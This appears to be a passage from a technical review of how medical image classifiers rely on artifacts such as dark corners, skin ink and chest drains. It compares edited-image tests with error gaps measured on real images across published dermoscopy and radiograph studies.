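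Lesion size may add to the problem. Dermatologists can often zoom in until the dark corners are out of view, but a large lesion may then no longer fit in the picture. Large lesions are therefore probably more common in dark-corner images. The 0.82 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used those same clean images to choose which version of the network to keep.

The results by corner size show how much of the fall is unrelated to the corners. The table is for the network trained on clean images, and the inpainting uses Telea's method.

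| Size of dark corners | Images per diagnosis | Specificity, real | Specificity, erased | Sensitivity, real | Sensitivity, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of the picture | 242 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Small | 909 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 488 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Large | 423 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

When the dark corners covered less than 1% of the image, accuracy was only 58%. Such a small area seems unlikely to cause a drop from 82%, and erasing it changed almost nothing. These images must be harder for the network for some other reason.

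Large corners did have an effect of their own. The network classified almost every lesion with large corners as melanoma. Erasing the corners raised specificity from 0.01 to 0.50 but lowered sensitivity from 0.99 to 0.72. Pewton and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an earlier test of a marketed classifier, where only large corners significantly lowered specificity.

Large natural dark corners pushed scores towards "melanoma", as inserted frames did in the 2020 experiment. But the two experiments used different networks, and the cause may differ. The network that Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested could have learned from its training images that frames go with malignancy. Pewton and colleagues trained theirs on images without dark corners, so it couldn't have learned any such link. They note that melanomas tend to be darker than other lesions, and a network that associates darkness with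 melanoma might respond to any large black area.

### Did training on pasted corners help with real ones?

Pewton and colleagues trained two more networks on the same clean images with dark corners pasted in. One network's images had crude corners, solid black with a sharp edge, and the other's had realistic corners that faded gradually into the skin. The researchers then tested all three networks on the real dark-corner images.

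| Training images | Accuracy, all real corners | Specificity, large corners | Sensitivity, large corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Crude pasted corners | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Realistic pasted corners | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Pewton and colleagues conclude from the higher specificity that a network can learn to ignore dark corners, but their figures for large corners suggest otherwise. On those images, the network trained on realistic corners correctly classified 80% of the harmless lesions but missed 61% of the melanomas, which would be a poor trade-off in a clinic. It seems to have switched from treating large corners as a sign of melanoma to treating them as a sign of a harmless lesion.

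The published figures can be used to check this reading because they include both kinds of test for all three networks. The edited-image test is the removal effect on images with large corners. The natural comparison is accuracy on real images with large corners minus accuracy on real images with corners under 1% of the picture. Using small-corner images is fairer than using the clean images because Pewton and colleagues assembled the large-corner and small-corner groups in the same way, although the lesions may still differ in size.

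| Training images | Diagnosis | Large minus tiny corners, real images | Removal effect, Telea | Removal effect, Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not melanoma | −0.25 | −0.49 | −0.42 |
| Clean | Melanoma | +0.09 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| Crude corners | Not melanoma | −0.23 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| Crude corners | Melanoma | +0.13 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Realistic corners | Not melanoma | +0.45 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
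| Realistic corners | Melanoma | −0.42 | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The two kinds of difference have the same sign in all six rows, including the reversal in the network trained on realistic corners. If that network had learned to ignore dark corners, both would be close to zero. Training on crude corners hardly changed the network's dependence on real large corners, which is about the same in the second pair of rows as in the first.

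The six matching signs are weaker evidence than six independent results would be. A single shift in a network's scores raises accuracy for one diagnosis and lowers it for the other, so each pair of rows is closer to one result than two. Two of the three networks also behave alike. Still, the edited-image test alone would have correctly predicted the direction of each network's errors on real images with large corners.

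The sizes of the effects agree much less well. For the first two networks, the edits produced roughly twice the difference found in real non-melanoma images, and for the third, they produced between a quarter and a half of it. One reason is that specificity can't fall below zero. The clean-trained network had a specificity of only 0.26 on images with tiny corners, so its specificity on real images could have fallen by at most 0.26. The choice of inpainting algorithm also changed the removal effect by up to 0.12 for the same network and images. Images with no corners may have been unusual for the two networks trained on pasted corners, which could have distorted their removal effects.

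Pewton and colleagues also made heatmaps, which show the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. On images with large corners, the clean-trained network's heatmaps were much brighter over the corners than over the central area (147 against 99, on a scale where 255 is full brightness). Training on crude corners reversed this pattern, with 111 over the corners and 135 over the central area, but that network still called 87% of the harmless lesions melanomas. A heatmap centred on the lesion therefore doesn't guarantee that the corners have stopped causing errors.

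The heatmaps did lead the researchers to a difference between real and pasted dark corners. When they raised the contrast of images with real corners, faint patterns appeared in areas that look plain black. They think light leaking from the lamps around the lens causes these patterns. Pasted corners lack them, so a network may be able to detect a pasted corner even when it looks real to a person.

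### Ink drawn on the skin

Inpainting and pasting both leave doubt about the edit. A dermatologist can avoid digital editing by photographing a lesion, drawing on the skin and photographing it again. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), an early study from Winkler's group, used this design with gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical skin markers. Winkler and colleagues later studied rulers, which they added digitally.

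The classifier was a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe, and the lesions were 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas.

| Images | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped to the lesion | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

The classifier classified 90 of the 107 moles as benign without ink beside them, but only 49 with it. The moles were the same in both conditions and the ink was real, so neither case mix nor unrealistic editing can explain the difference. The researchers suggest that markings were common in the melanoma images used for training, and that the classifier therefore learned to associate ink with melanoma.

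Two photographs of the same mole can differ in ways unrelated to ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how much such differences change a classifier's output. They took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions, varying the zoom and rotation or repeating the same shot, and ran them through a certified commercial classifier. The predicted class changed 7.5% of the time, and the malignancy score moved by 0.102 on average. The classifier's results were most consistent across repeated shots.

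At a rate of 7.5%, predictions would change for about eight of the 107 moles, and some of those changes would cancel out. The ink study found a net change of 41. Even if all eight had gone the same way, they would explain only a fifth of it, assuming the earlier classifier was about as stable as the one Zimmermann and colleagues tested. This variation could be a serious problem for an artifact with a small effect, however, and researchers would have to photograph each lesion several times in each condition.

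The cropped images allow a direct measurement of editing error, which is rarely possible. Cropping is a crude way to remove the ink because it also removes everything else around the lesion. With only the marked and cropped photographs, the researchers would have calculated a removal effect of 45.8 − 97.2 = −51.4 percentage points. The true figure, calculated from the unmarked photographs, is 45.8 − 84.1 = −38.3. Cropping therefore had an editing error of +13.1 points, or 14 moles that the classifier cleared only because of the crop. The classifier may have done better on the cropped images because the lesion filled more of the picture or because other distractions were gone.

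The same approach could show whether digital ink is a good substitute for real ink. It would require three images of each lesion, one unmarked, one with digital ink and one with real ink in the same place. If both kinds of ink changed the classifier's output equally, researchers could use digital ink with some confidence on lesions that can't be photographed again. The design would also work for rulers, and might work for dark corners, which depend partly on zoom. It would not work for chest drains, because doctors can't insert one just to take an image.

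Marked pairs still don't give the natural gap, because researchers in such a study mark every lesion, whereas clinicians choose which ones to mark.

Ink has the same effect on at least one much newer and more general model. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Many of the real images that most strongly activated two of the model's internal concepts, tattoos and purpura (bleeding under the skin), showed blue or purple ink. Adding blue and purple dots to AI-generated pictures of plain skin then raised the model's predicted probability of malignancy. The real images gave good reason to test ink, but the generated skin had no lesion and no diagnosis, so the change in probability can't be compared with an error rate.

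### A missed chance to compare the two tests

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, came close to the comparison across several models that dermoscopy mostly lacks. They were testing ICON, a method that estimates how much of the variation inside a network each artifact or diagnosis explains. They pasted an imitation microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained ten VGG-16 networks, with the share rising from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. Across these networks, ICON's estimate for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all the listed artifacts and diagnoses.

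They also measured reliance by comparing each network's accuracy on test images with and without the pasted lenses. The difference rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. These figures are for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, and the dataset lists nine diagnoses. The lens appeared only in melanoma images, so accuracy for the other diagnoses was the same in both versions of the test set. A 7-point change in the average therefore means that accuracy on melanomas changed by about 60 points.

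The lens helped the networks in this test because it pointed to the correct diagnosis, but they might mistake other lesions photographed through a visible lens for melanomas. Rane and colleagues excluded all 795 real images with this artifact from ISIC 2019. They had a good reason to keep these images out of training, since they needed one network trained without the artifact, but they could still have used them as an extra test set.

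Such a test would be simple to interpret because the ten networks differ mainly in how often the lens accompanied melanoma. If reliance on the pasted lens carries over to real ones, false alarms on real lens images should increase from the first network to the last. If they don't, the networks have learned to recognise the pasted lens and not lenses in general. This could happen because the same kind of pasted lens appears in both training and test images. The networks would also need testing on real images without the lens, to separate any change in false alarms from a change in general performance. The number of usable images would depend on how the 795 divide between diagnoses.

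Until recently, researchers could reasonably skip such comparisons because they lacked labels. The masks in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* now provide much of the labeling needed for ISIC 2019. Three reviewers independently checked the ink masks and two checked the dark-corner masks, and they settled disagreements with senior investigators. Researchers can also use the masks to choose exactly which pixels to erase.

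Researchers will have to define artifacts carefully. This release lists 3,445 ISIC 2019 images with rulers, while the labels that Rane and colleagues used for the same collection list only 260, so the two teams can't have applied the same definition. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues count a single graduation mark as a ruler, which would presumably bring their total closer to the larger number. If the shorter list is used, about one in eight of the images labeled as having no ruler could contain one.

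Dark corners look like the best place to start, because there are 9,187 images and each mask records how much of the picture is dark. Researchers could compare images with large and tiny corners within a single diagnosis and a single source collection, which Pewton and colleagues' mixture of sources did not allow. Researchers could then erase the same corners to see whether the two results match.

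## What the chest radiograph studies found

Researchers have measured errors on real radiographs with chest drains several times, but few have run an edited-image test on the same classifiers. Weng et al. and Stammel et al. did both. In most other studies, the results on real and edited images come from different models, so only their direction can be compared.

### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

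In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the errors of a public copy of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH-CXR14 radiographs. A radiologist reviewed the misclassified images and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one.

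This comparison is informative, although AUROC often hides errors within one diagnosis. Both figures measure how well the classifier ranks pneumothorax images above images without pneumothorax. If the images without pneumothorax are the same in both cases, each AUROC is the average sensitivity over cut-offs set at each of those images' scores. The difference of 0.17 is then a natural gap in sensitivity, averaged over those cut-offs.

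Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, as 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. This gap exaggerates the problem because the test set had four drained pneumothoraces for every undrained one. If both values were calculated with the same false positives, a classifier that detected both kinds equally well would still score 0.90 and 0.69. There is a smaller discrepancy in the AUROC figures. If the same comparison images were used throughout, the overall AUROC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the paper gives 0.87, so the figures may come from slightly different images or labels.

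Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found a gap with their CheXpert classifiers, and it changed little with the amount of training data. On CheXpert test images, the gap was 0.104 after training on 4,000 images and 0.080 after training on 24,000. On NIH-CXR14 images, it ranged from 0.124 to 0.171 with no steady trend. Oakden-Rayner supplied the drain labels for the NIH-CXR14 images, so the result on those images is not fully independent of the 2019 result.

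Neither study tested patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax as a separate group. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues in Munich did so in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), which tested CheXNet and a second algorithm on 6,434 radiographs of patients lying on their backs. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax in one lung was 0.765. It rose to 0.875 when the researchers compared large, drained pneumothoraces with patients who had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. When they compared undrained pneumothoraces with drained patients who had no pneumothorax, the algorithms could not tell the two groups apart. That comparison amounts to a trap set of real images, because the presence or absence of a drain suggests the wrong diagnosis in every image.

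Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested newer algorithms on about half of these patients' images. Leaving out pneumothorax in both lungs, the cells were:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 507 | 293 |
| No drain | 170 | 2,009 |

Two of the algorithms had similar designs but different training data. An outline of the pneumothorax accompanied 47% of the pneumothorax images used to train Algorithm 1 and all of those used to train Algorithm 2. The outlines mark where the disease is, which should make a network less likely to learn to detect the chest drain instead.

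| Classifier | Test images | AUROC, drain | AUROC, no drain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet copy | NIH-CXR14 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Trained on 24,000 CheXpert images | CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.080 |
| Trained on 24,000 CheXpert images | NIH-CXR14 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |
| Algorithm 1 | Munich | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.166 |
| Algorithm 2 | Munich | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.061 |

The gap for Algorithm 2 is 63% smaller than for Algorithm 1, but partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUROCs imply that drained pneumothoraces scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than undrained ones with Algorithm 1, and 0.39 higher with Algorithm 2. By that measure the gap shrank by about 40%. The outlines may not explain the whole reduction either, since Algorithm 2's training images also came from more hospitals, including the one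 in Munich, which supplied about 3% of them.

For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the drain no longer made a significant difference to Algorithm 2's performance. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that some bias remained for smaller ones because annotators couldn't outline the smallest, so these never entered the training set.

A gap of 0.17 is common among classifiers trained on public collections, but some classifiers show little or no gap. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes an algorithm that performed about equally well on x-rays with and without chest tubes. Seah and colleagues (*BMJ Open*, 2021) tested a pneumothorax detector with an AUROC of 0.981 and found its performance statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined. They treated an AUROC difference above 0.05 as clinically significant.

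### What else differs about patients with drains

Patients with a chest drain have already been treated, so their lungs may have re-expanded by the time of the radiograph, with less pneumothorax visible, or none. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that NIH-CXR14 includes positive labels on post-treatment images. A classifier that relied only on air outside the lung would do badly on such images. Detecting the drain would make a classifier appear more accurate, because its output would match the label even if no pneumothorax was visible.

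On the other hand, drained pneumothoraces may be larger and therefore easier to see, at least before the drain has had time to work. Doctors can leave some small pneumothoraces to heal without a drain. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites earlier work in which patients with air gaps of up to 35 mm on a CT scan could safely go without one. The software it tested was much more sensitive to gaps over 35 mm than to smaller ones on radiographs of patients lying down.

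Position and equipment probably also make images of patients with chest drains harder to classify. Rueckel and colleagues note that images taken at the bedside with a mobile machine may be rotated or tilted, or show other parts of the body. Because these influences have opposing effects, we can't assume that the case-mix difference is small or predict its sign.

The Munich images allow a partial check. All the patients were lying down, and the drained and undrained pneumothoraces were of similar sizes:

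| Width of the pneumothorax | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 40% | 41% |
| 1–2 cm | 32% | 27% |
| Over 2 cm | 28% | 32% |

The undrained group had slightly more large pneumothoraces, which should have helped the classifiers. Yet Algorithm 1's AUROC was 0.166 lower on that group, so neither pneumothorax size nor patients lying down can explain the gap. Other catheters, the severity of the patients' illness and the effects of treatment could still explain it.

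The images without pneumothorax provide better evidence that the drain itself matters. If drained pneumothoraces scored higher only because they were easier to see, a drain would not raise the score when there was no pneumothorax. But the Munich group found that AUROC fell for almost every size of pneumothorax when the comparison patients had drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) likewise found that classifiers gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Something else that accompanies drains could explain this pattern only if it raised scores in both groups. Other tubes might do that, as might a small remaining pneumothorax that doesn't show clearly enough for a radiologist to label it. Rueckel and colleagues acknowledge that their drained controls may include such patients, though they doubt that an algorithm could detect what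 a radiologist can't.

### Erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain

Pérez-García and colleagues used their editor, RadEdit, to produce images with a drain but no pneumothorax, which is a scarce combination. They erased the pneumothorax and left the drain in place, whereas most edited-image tests change the artifact, as Weng and colleagues did with drains.

It is hard to erase a drain without also erasing the pneumothorax, or the reverse, because an editor can learn the link between them. Images whose reports describe a normal chest rarely contain a drain, so a request for a normal chest can remove both. LANCE, an editing method that uses a text prompt and no masks, did this in one image. In another, it kept most of the drain but turned the pneumothorax into something like a wire. If an editor removes both, the classifier can correctly predict no pneumothorax because the drain is gone,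 and the test will miss its reliance on drains.

RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask marks the pneumothorax, and the keep mask marks the drain. The editor is a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the radiograph, in these steps:

1. The software adds increasing amounts of noise to the original and stores the noisy version from each stage.
2. It starts again from the noisiest version and removes the noise stage by stage. At each stage, the model estimates the noise twice, once guided by the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest, and once without a prompt.
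3. Inside the edit mask, the software exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Outside it, the software uses the unprompted estimate, so the surrounding tissue can adjust to the edit but the prompt doesn't alter it directly.
4. Inside the keep mask, the software discards the result and restores the stored version of the original from the same stage.

Write u for the unprompted noise estimate and p for the prompted one. Let E be 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside, and let K do the same for the keep mask. Then at each stage

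noise estimate = u + 15 × E × (p − u)

next version = K × stored original + (1 − K) × edited version

The factor of 15 pushes the masked area strongly towards a normal lung. The second line undoes any change to the drain before the next stage begins.

Both masks came from annotations in CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest radiographs. The team also tried DiffEdit, which predicts its own edit mask, but the predicted masks often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain. They scored 18 for overlap with the annotated pneumothorax, where 100 is perfect overlap.

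Even with annotated masks, an edit that removes a pneumothorax but keeps the drain may leave a narrow strip of the original pneumothorax beside the drain. The team widened the masks because the annotations often left out the edges of the pneumothorax or drain. A drain can run straight through a pneumothorax, and where the two masks overlap, the software preserves the original image because it applies the keep mask last.

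A separate model then compared each edit with the intended change from "Pneumothorax" to a normal chest, and the team discarded the poor matches. This left 628 edited images (629 in some parts of the paper). The test set of real images had 16 with a drain and no pneumothorax.

The team tested two classifiers, each trained five times. The biased model was trained on CANDID-PTX, where drains are strongly linked to pneumothorax. The stronger model was trained on another dataset, SIIM-ACR, to outline each pneumothorax as well as detect it.

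| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 93.3% (± 0.6) | 17.9% (± 3.7) |
| Stronger model | 93.7% (± 1.3) | 81.7% (± 7.1) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the five training runs. Accuracy on the ordinary test set could not have revealed the problem, because only 16 of its 1,865 images show a chest drain without pneumothorax. Getting all 16 wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

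The fall from 93.3% to 17.9% is not an edited-image effect as defined here, because 93.3% is accuracy over both diagnoses and 17.9% is specificity, since every edited image should count as free of pneumothorax. To measure the drain's effect, the team could erase the drain from the same 628 images and test the classifier again. If specificity rose from 17.9% to 90%, for example, the drain would account for about 72 percentage points.

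### Does the stronger model rule out bad edits?

Pérez-García and colleagues included the stronger model to show that flaws in the edits did not cause the biased model's failure. One possible flaw is that the editor left an obvious pneumothorax in most images. A good pneumothorax detector should then have found it, but the stronger model reported a pneumothorax in only 18.3% of the edited images, compared with 82.1% for the biased model. Leftover pneumothorax therefore can't easily account for most of the biased model's false alarms.

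But an editing flaw could affect one model more than the other. The two models differ in design, training data and training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate reliance on drains. The difference in training data may matter most. Rueckel and colleagues note that the SIIM images they used come from NIH-CXR14, which, unlike CANDID-PTX, is one of the three collections RadEdit was trained on. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing an unfamiliar kind of image makes it look more like the editor's training images. The edits may therefore have made the CANDID-PTX radiographs more familiar to the stronger model and less familiar to the biased one. Pérez-García and colleagues saw only minor distortions of this kind with RadEdit, so the effect is probably small, but comparing these two models can't measure it.

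The biased model might also have memorised some of the radiographs, since the paper describes editing "the original training data". If some of the 628 originals came from the CANDID-PTX training images, the biased model had already learned to label those radiographs as pneumothorax. The stronger model was not trained on CANDID-PTX.

It is also unclear why the stronger model scored lower on the edited images than on the ordinary test set. The team attributes the drop to some remaining dependence on drains, but leftover strips of pneumothorax or other editing flaws would also lower the score. Blinded readers later rejected 18% of RadEdit's edits in the study by Afaq and Raza.

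To separate these possibilities better, the team could run a control, using RadEdit to erase pneumothoraces from CANDID-PTX images that had no drain. If the biased model classified most of those images as free of pneumothorax, but only 17.9% of the ones with drains, the editing process alone could not explain the difference. Differences between the two groups of patients could still contribute, so erasing the drain from the images already edited remains the most direct test.

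### What the 16 real images could settle

The 16 real images with a drain and no pneumothorax are the natural counterpart to the edited images. Pérez-García and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for these 16 in the main text or appendices.

Sixteen images are too few to confirm a specificity like 17.9%. The nearest possible result is 3 correct out of 16, or 19%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 43%.

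The 16 images could still reveal a large disagreement. If the biased model had classified 12 of them as negative, the interval would run from about 50% to 90%, which is incompatible with 17.9%. The edited images would then have greatly exaggerated the number of false alarms, at least for patients like those 16. The result on the 16 images would have been worth reporting even though it couldn't establish close agreement.

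One reason to expect different results on the edited and real images is the direction of the drain. Pérez-García and colleagues explain in a glossary that drains for pneumothorax point towards the top of the chest, while drains for fluid point towards the bottom. Every edited image was made from a radiograph of a patient with pneumothorax. Among real patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, some had a pneumothorax that has resolved, and others have a drain to remove fluid. A classifier that associates pneumothorax with an upward-pointing drain might therefore raise fewer false alarms on the real images than on the edited ones.

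The 293 drained controls in Munich would allow a much more precise test, since a specificity of 18% would have an interval of about ±4 points. Researchers could also separate the controls by the reason for the drain, if the hospital's records include it. So far, the two studies' results agree only in direction, and the studies tested different classifiers. In both, models trained on outlines of the pneumothorax handled drains better.

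### COVID-19 images from two sources

In a similar test on COVID-19, the same team trained a biased classifier on positive images from BIMCV and negative images from MIMIC-CXR. These collections differ in their text markers and in how much of the body the image shows, so a classifier can tell them apart without learning anything about COVID-19. The team then used RadEdit to erase the signs of the disease from 2,774 positive images, leaving everything outside the marked areas unchanged.

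The biased classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% on its ordinary test set to 5.5% on the edited images. A stronger classifier, trained on positive and negative images from BIMCV alone, scored 74.4% and 76.0% respectively. This classifier is a better control than the stronger pneumothorax model because the two COVID-19 classifiers used the same positive training images and apparently the same network design, so they differed mainly in where their negative images came from.

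Many of the edited images probably began as training images. BIMCV supplied 384 positive test images and 344 for validation, so at least 2,046 of the 2,774 originals came from the training set, unless the team edited some images more than once. But the stronger classifier had trained on the same originals with the same positive labels, and it still classified 76.0% of the edited versions as negative. It therefore seems unlikely that the biased classifier scored 5.5% because it recognised the originals.

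For this experiment, the team already had 1,914 real negative images from BIMCV, which they used for training and validating the stronger classifier but never for testing. These images carry the collection's real markers and framing without COVID-19, the combination RadEdit was meant to produce. The biased classifier hadn't seen any of them, so running it on them would have measured its specificity on real images to within a few percentage points.

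### Changing the direction of the X-rays

Xing and colleagues reported results on both edited and real images for the same classifiers, which they had trained to link effusion with the X-ray view (PA or AP). The X-rays pass from back to front in PA images and from front to back in AP images. At the highest bias level, 81.0% of the PA training images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP images.

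The table gives means over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets for the two measures of interest. The view gap is the absolute difference in AUROC between real AP images and real PA images.

| Bias level | Effusion in training, AP | Effusion in training, PA | AUROC, real images | AUROC, view edited | Predictions changed by the edit | View gap, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
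| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 0.841 | 0.748 | 7.0% (± 2.2) | 0.081 (± 0.012) |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 0.816 | 0.663 | 25.3% (± 4.2) | 0.062 (± 0.023) |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% (± 19.7) | 0.084 (± 0.054) |

The share of changed predictions rose more than eightfold, but the view gap was almost the same at the end as at the start. Adding the same amount to every score in a view does not change the AUROC within that view. Even a classifier that predicted effusion from the view alone would have an AUROC of 0.5 in both views and therefore a view gap of zero, the best possible result.

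The view gap is also an absolute value, so random variation can't cancel out. At the highest bias level, the standard deviation between runs was 0.054. With that much variation, the average gap would be about 0.04 even if the true difference were zero. Much of the 0.084 gap could therefore be noise.

Overall AUROC on real images was more informative, since it fell from 0.841 to 0.703. A classifier that used only the view would reach an AUROC of 0.96 on images with the same link between view and effusion as the most biased training set. The trained classifier scored far lower, so its test images probably had a much weaker link, which revealed some of the shortcut's harm to performance. Some of the fall may also have occurred because the most biased training set contained only 31 AP images with effusion, too few to learn much about how effusion looks in that view.

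Changing the view may have altered some signs of effusion. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check whether an edit preserved the patient's effusion status. These agreed with the original status for 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age, although they also make mistakes on real images. At the lowest bias level, where the view was of little help in predicting effusion, only 7.0% of predictions changed after the view was edited, so unintended changes to signs of effusion seldom moved a prediction across the cut-off.

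A fairer comparison would measure the gap between real AP and PA images within one diagnosis, and use a cut-off of 0.5 for both tests. Among patients without effusion, the researchers would subtract specificity in real AP images from specificity in real PA images. They would then measure how much specificity changes when AP images are edited into PA images, and separately when PA images are edited into AP images. Repeating the comparison for patients with effusion would show whether the shortcut also causes missed cases in AP images.

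## Working out why the two tests disagree

Xing and colleagues' two results seemed to conflict only because AUROC calculated within one view could not detect the shortcut. Other disagreements come from the patients, the edits or the classifier, and each cause leads to a different conclusion.

### Is the disagreement larger than chance?

Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 0.76 on 100 images of harmless lesions with a ruler, 0.86 on the same images after a researcher erases the ruler, and 0.78 on 100 images of harmless lesions taken without one. The removal effect is −0.10 and the natural gap is −0.02, so the tests seem to disagree.

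The two tests disagree by 0.08, which is the measured case-mix difference (0.86 − 0.78). The 95% interval is about ±0.11, so chance could explain all of it. *meval* (2025) points out that groups containing different patients, as these do, need different statistics from the paired methods researchers use to compare two models on the same images.

### A large edited-image effect but no natural gap

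Errors in the two diagnoses can cancel out. Take 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, and an artifact that pushes scores towards "malignant":

| Correct predictions | Without the artifact | With the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Benign lesions | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| All lesions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

Sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.65, but accuracy stays at 0.80. An edited-image test that counts flips would find at least 30 in 200 images, while a comparison of overall accuracy on real images would show no gap. If both tests measured the change in accuracy separately for each diagnosis, they could agree, at +0.15 for malignant lesions and −0.15 for benign ones.

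The errors cancel only because the test set has equal numbers of each diagnosis. In a clinic where 10% of the lesions are malignant, the artifact would lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.68. Among 1,000 lesions, the classifier would catch 15 more melanomas and raise 135 more false alarms.

If the mismatch remains within one diagnosis, the researcher should check the edits. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a study of how edited images can correct shortcuts, Alavi (2026) recommends a control that performs the same operation as the edit, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Extreme scores tend to change under any large edit, so a control that alters the image less would make the artifact look too important. For rulers, the researcher could replace one ruler with another of the same design. If that changes the scores as much as erasing the ruler does, the effect probably comes from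 the editing.

The control edit should also be as close to the lesion as the artifact was. Gurram and colleagues made control edits to images in which an early version of their model had correctly found a lesion. With one inpainting tool, the model then missed 12.6% of the intact lesions after an edit elsewhere in the image and 20.3% after an edit in a ring around the lesion. With another tool, the figures were 4.2% and 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

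Passing an image through the editor without changing anything is a weaker control. *PRISM* (2025) describes a chest radiograph editor whose reconstructions of unedited images hardly altered a classifier's outputs, but the editor may still damage an image when it removes something.

None of these controls would detect an edit that also alters signs of the disease. Alavi calls such an edit a false accept if it passes an automatic check, and estimates the share of false accepts by auditing a random sample. The audit also limits how much of the edited-image effect false accepts could explain. Suppose an edit flips 30% of predictions and 10% of the accepted edits are false accepts. If every false accept caused a flip, the flip rate among the valid edits would be 0.20 / 0.90 = 22%. If none did, it would be 0.30 / 0.90 = 33%, so the classifier relies on the artifact in either case.

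An inserted artifact may also differ from real ones in a way that affects the classifier. This is likely if inserting rulers has a large effect but erasing real rulers from images with the same diagnosis has almost none, provided the erasures are complete and the scores are close enough to the cut-off to flip. Experts can't settle the question by looking at the images. In the study by Gurram and colleagues, a network trained to detect control edits reached an AUROC of 0.826, whereas two specialists reached only 0.64 and 0.68 when trying to tell edited images from unedited ones. If the effect disappears when the researcher pastes in rulers cut from real photographs, the classifier was responding to something specific to the artificial rulers, and the original insertion result does not predict errors on real images.

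The remaining possibility is that the classifier relies on the artifact but the natural subgroup contains easier cases. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises the possibility that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking lesions in ink, such as thick melanomas. Thicker melanomas can be much easier to classify. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven dermatologists tried to tell invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of skin. They recognised 60% of the invasive melanomas thinner than 0.5 mm, 84% of those between 0.51 and 0.80 mm, and all of those over 1 mm. If thickness helps a classifier in the same way, ink could cause it to miss melanomas without producing a gap between real images with and without ink, because the inked melanomas would be easier to recognise in the first place.

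The researcher can check this with a severity trend, which plots accuracy against severity separately for images with and without the artifact. If accuracy is lower with ink at every thickness, the easier cases were hiding the ink's effect. The clinic's error rate on inked melanomas is then acceptable only while doctors keep marking mainly thick ones.

### A small edited-image effect but a large natural gap

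Here the cases with the artifact may be harder, and the severity trend is again the first thing to check. It can also rule out severity as the explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet was poor at detecting pneumothorax without a drain in every size group, and notably better when a drain was present.

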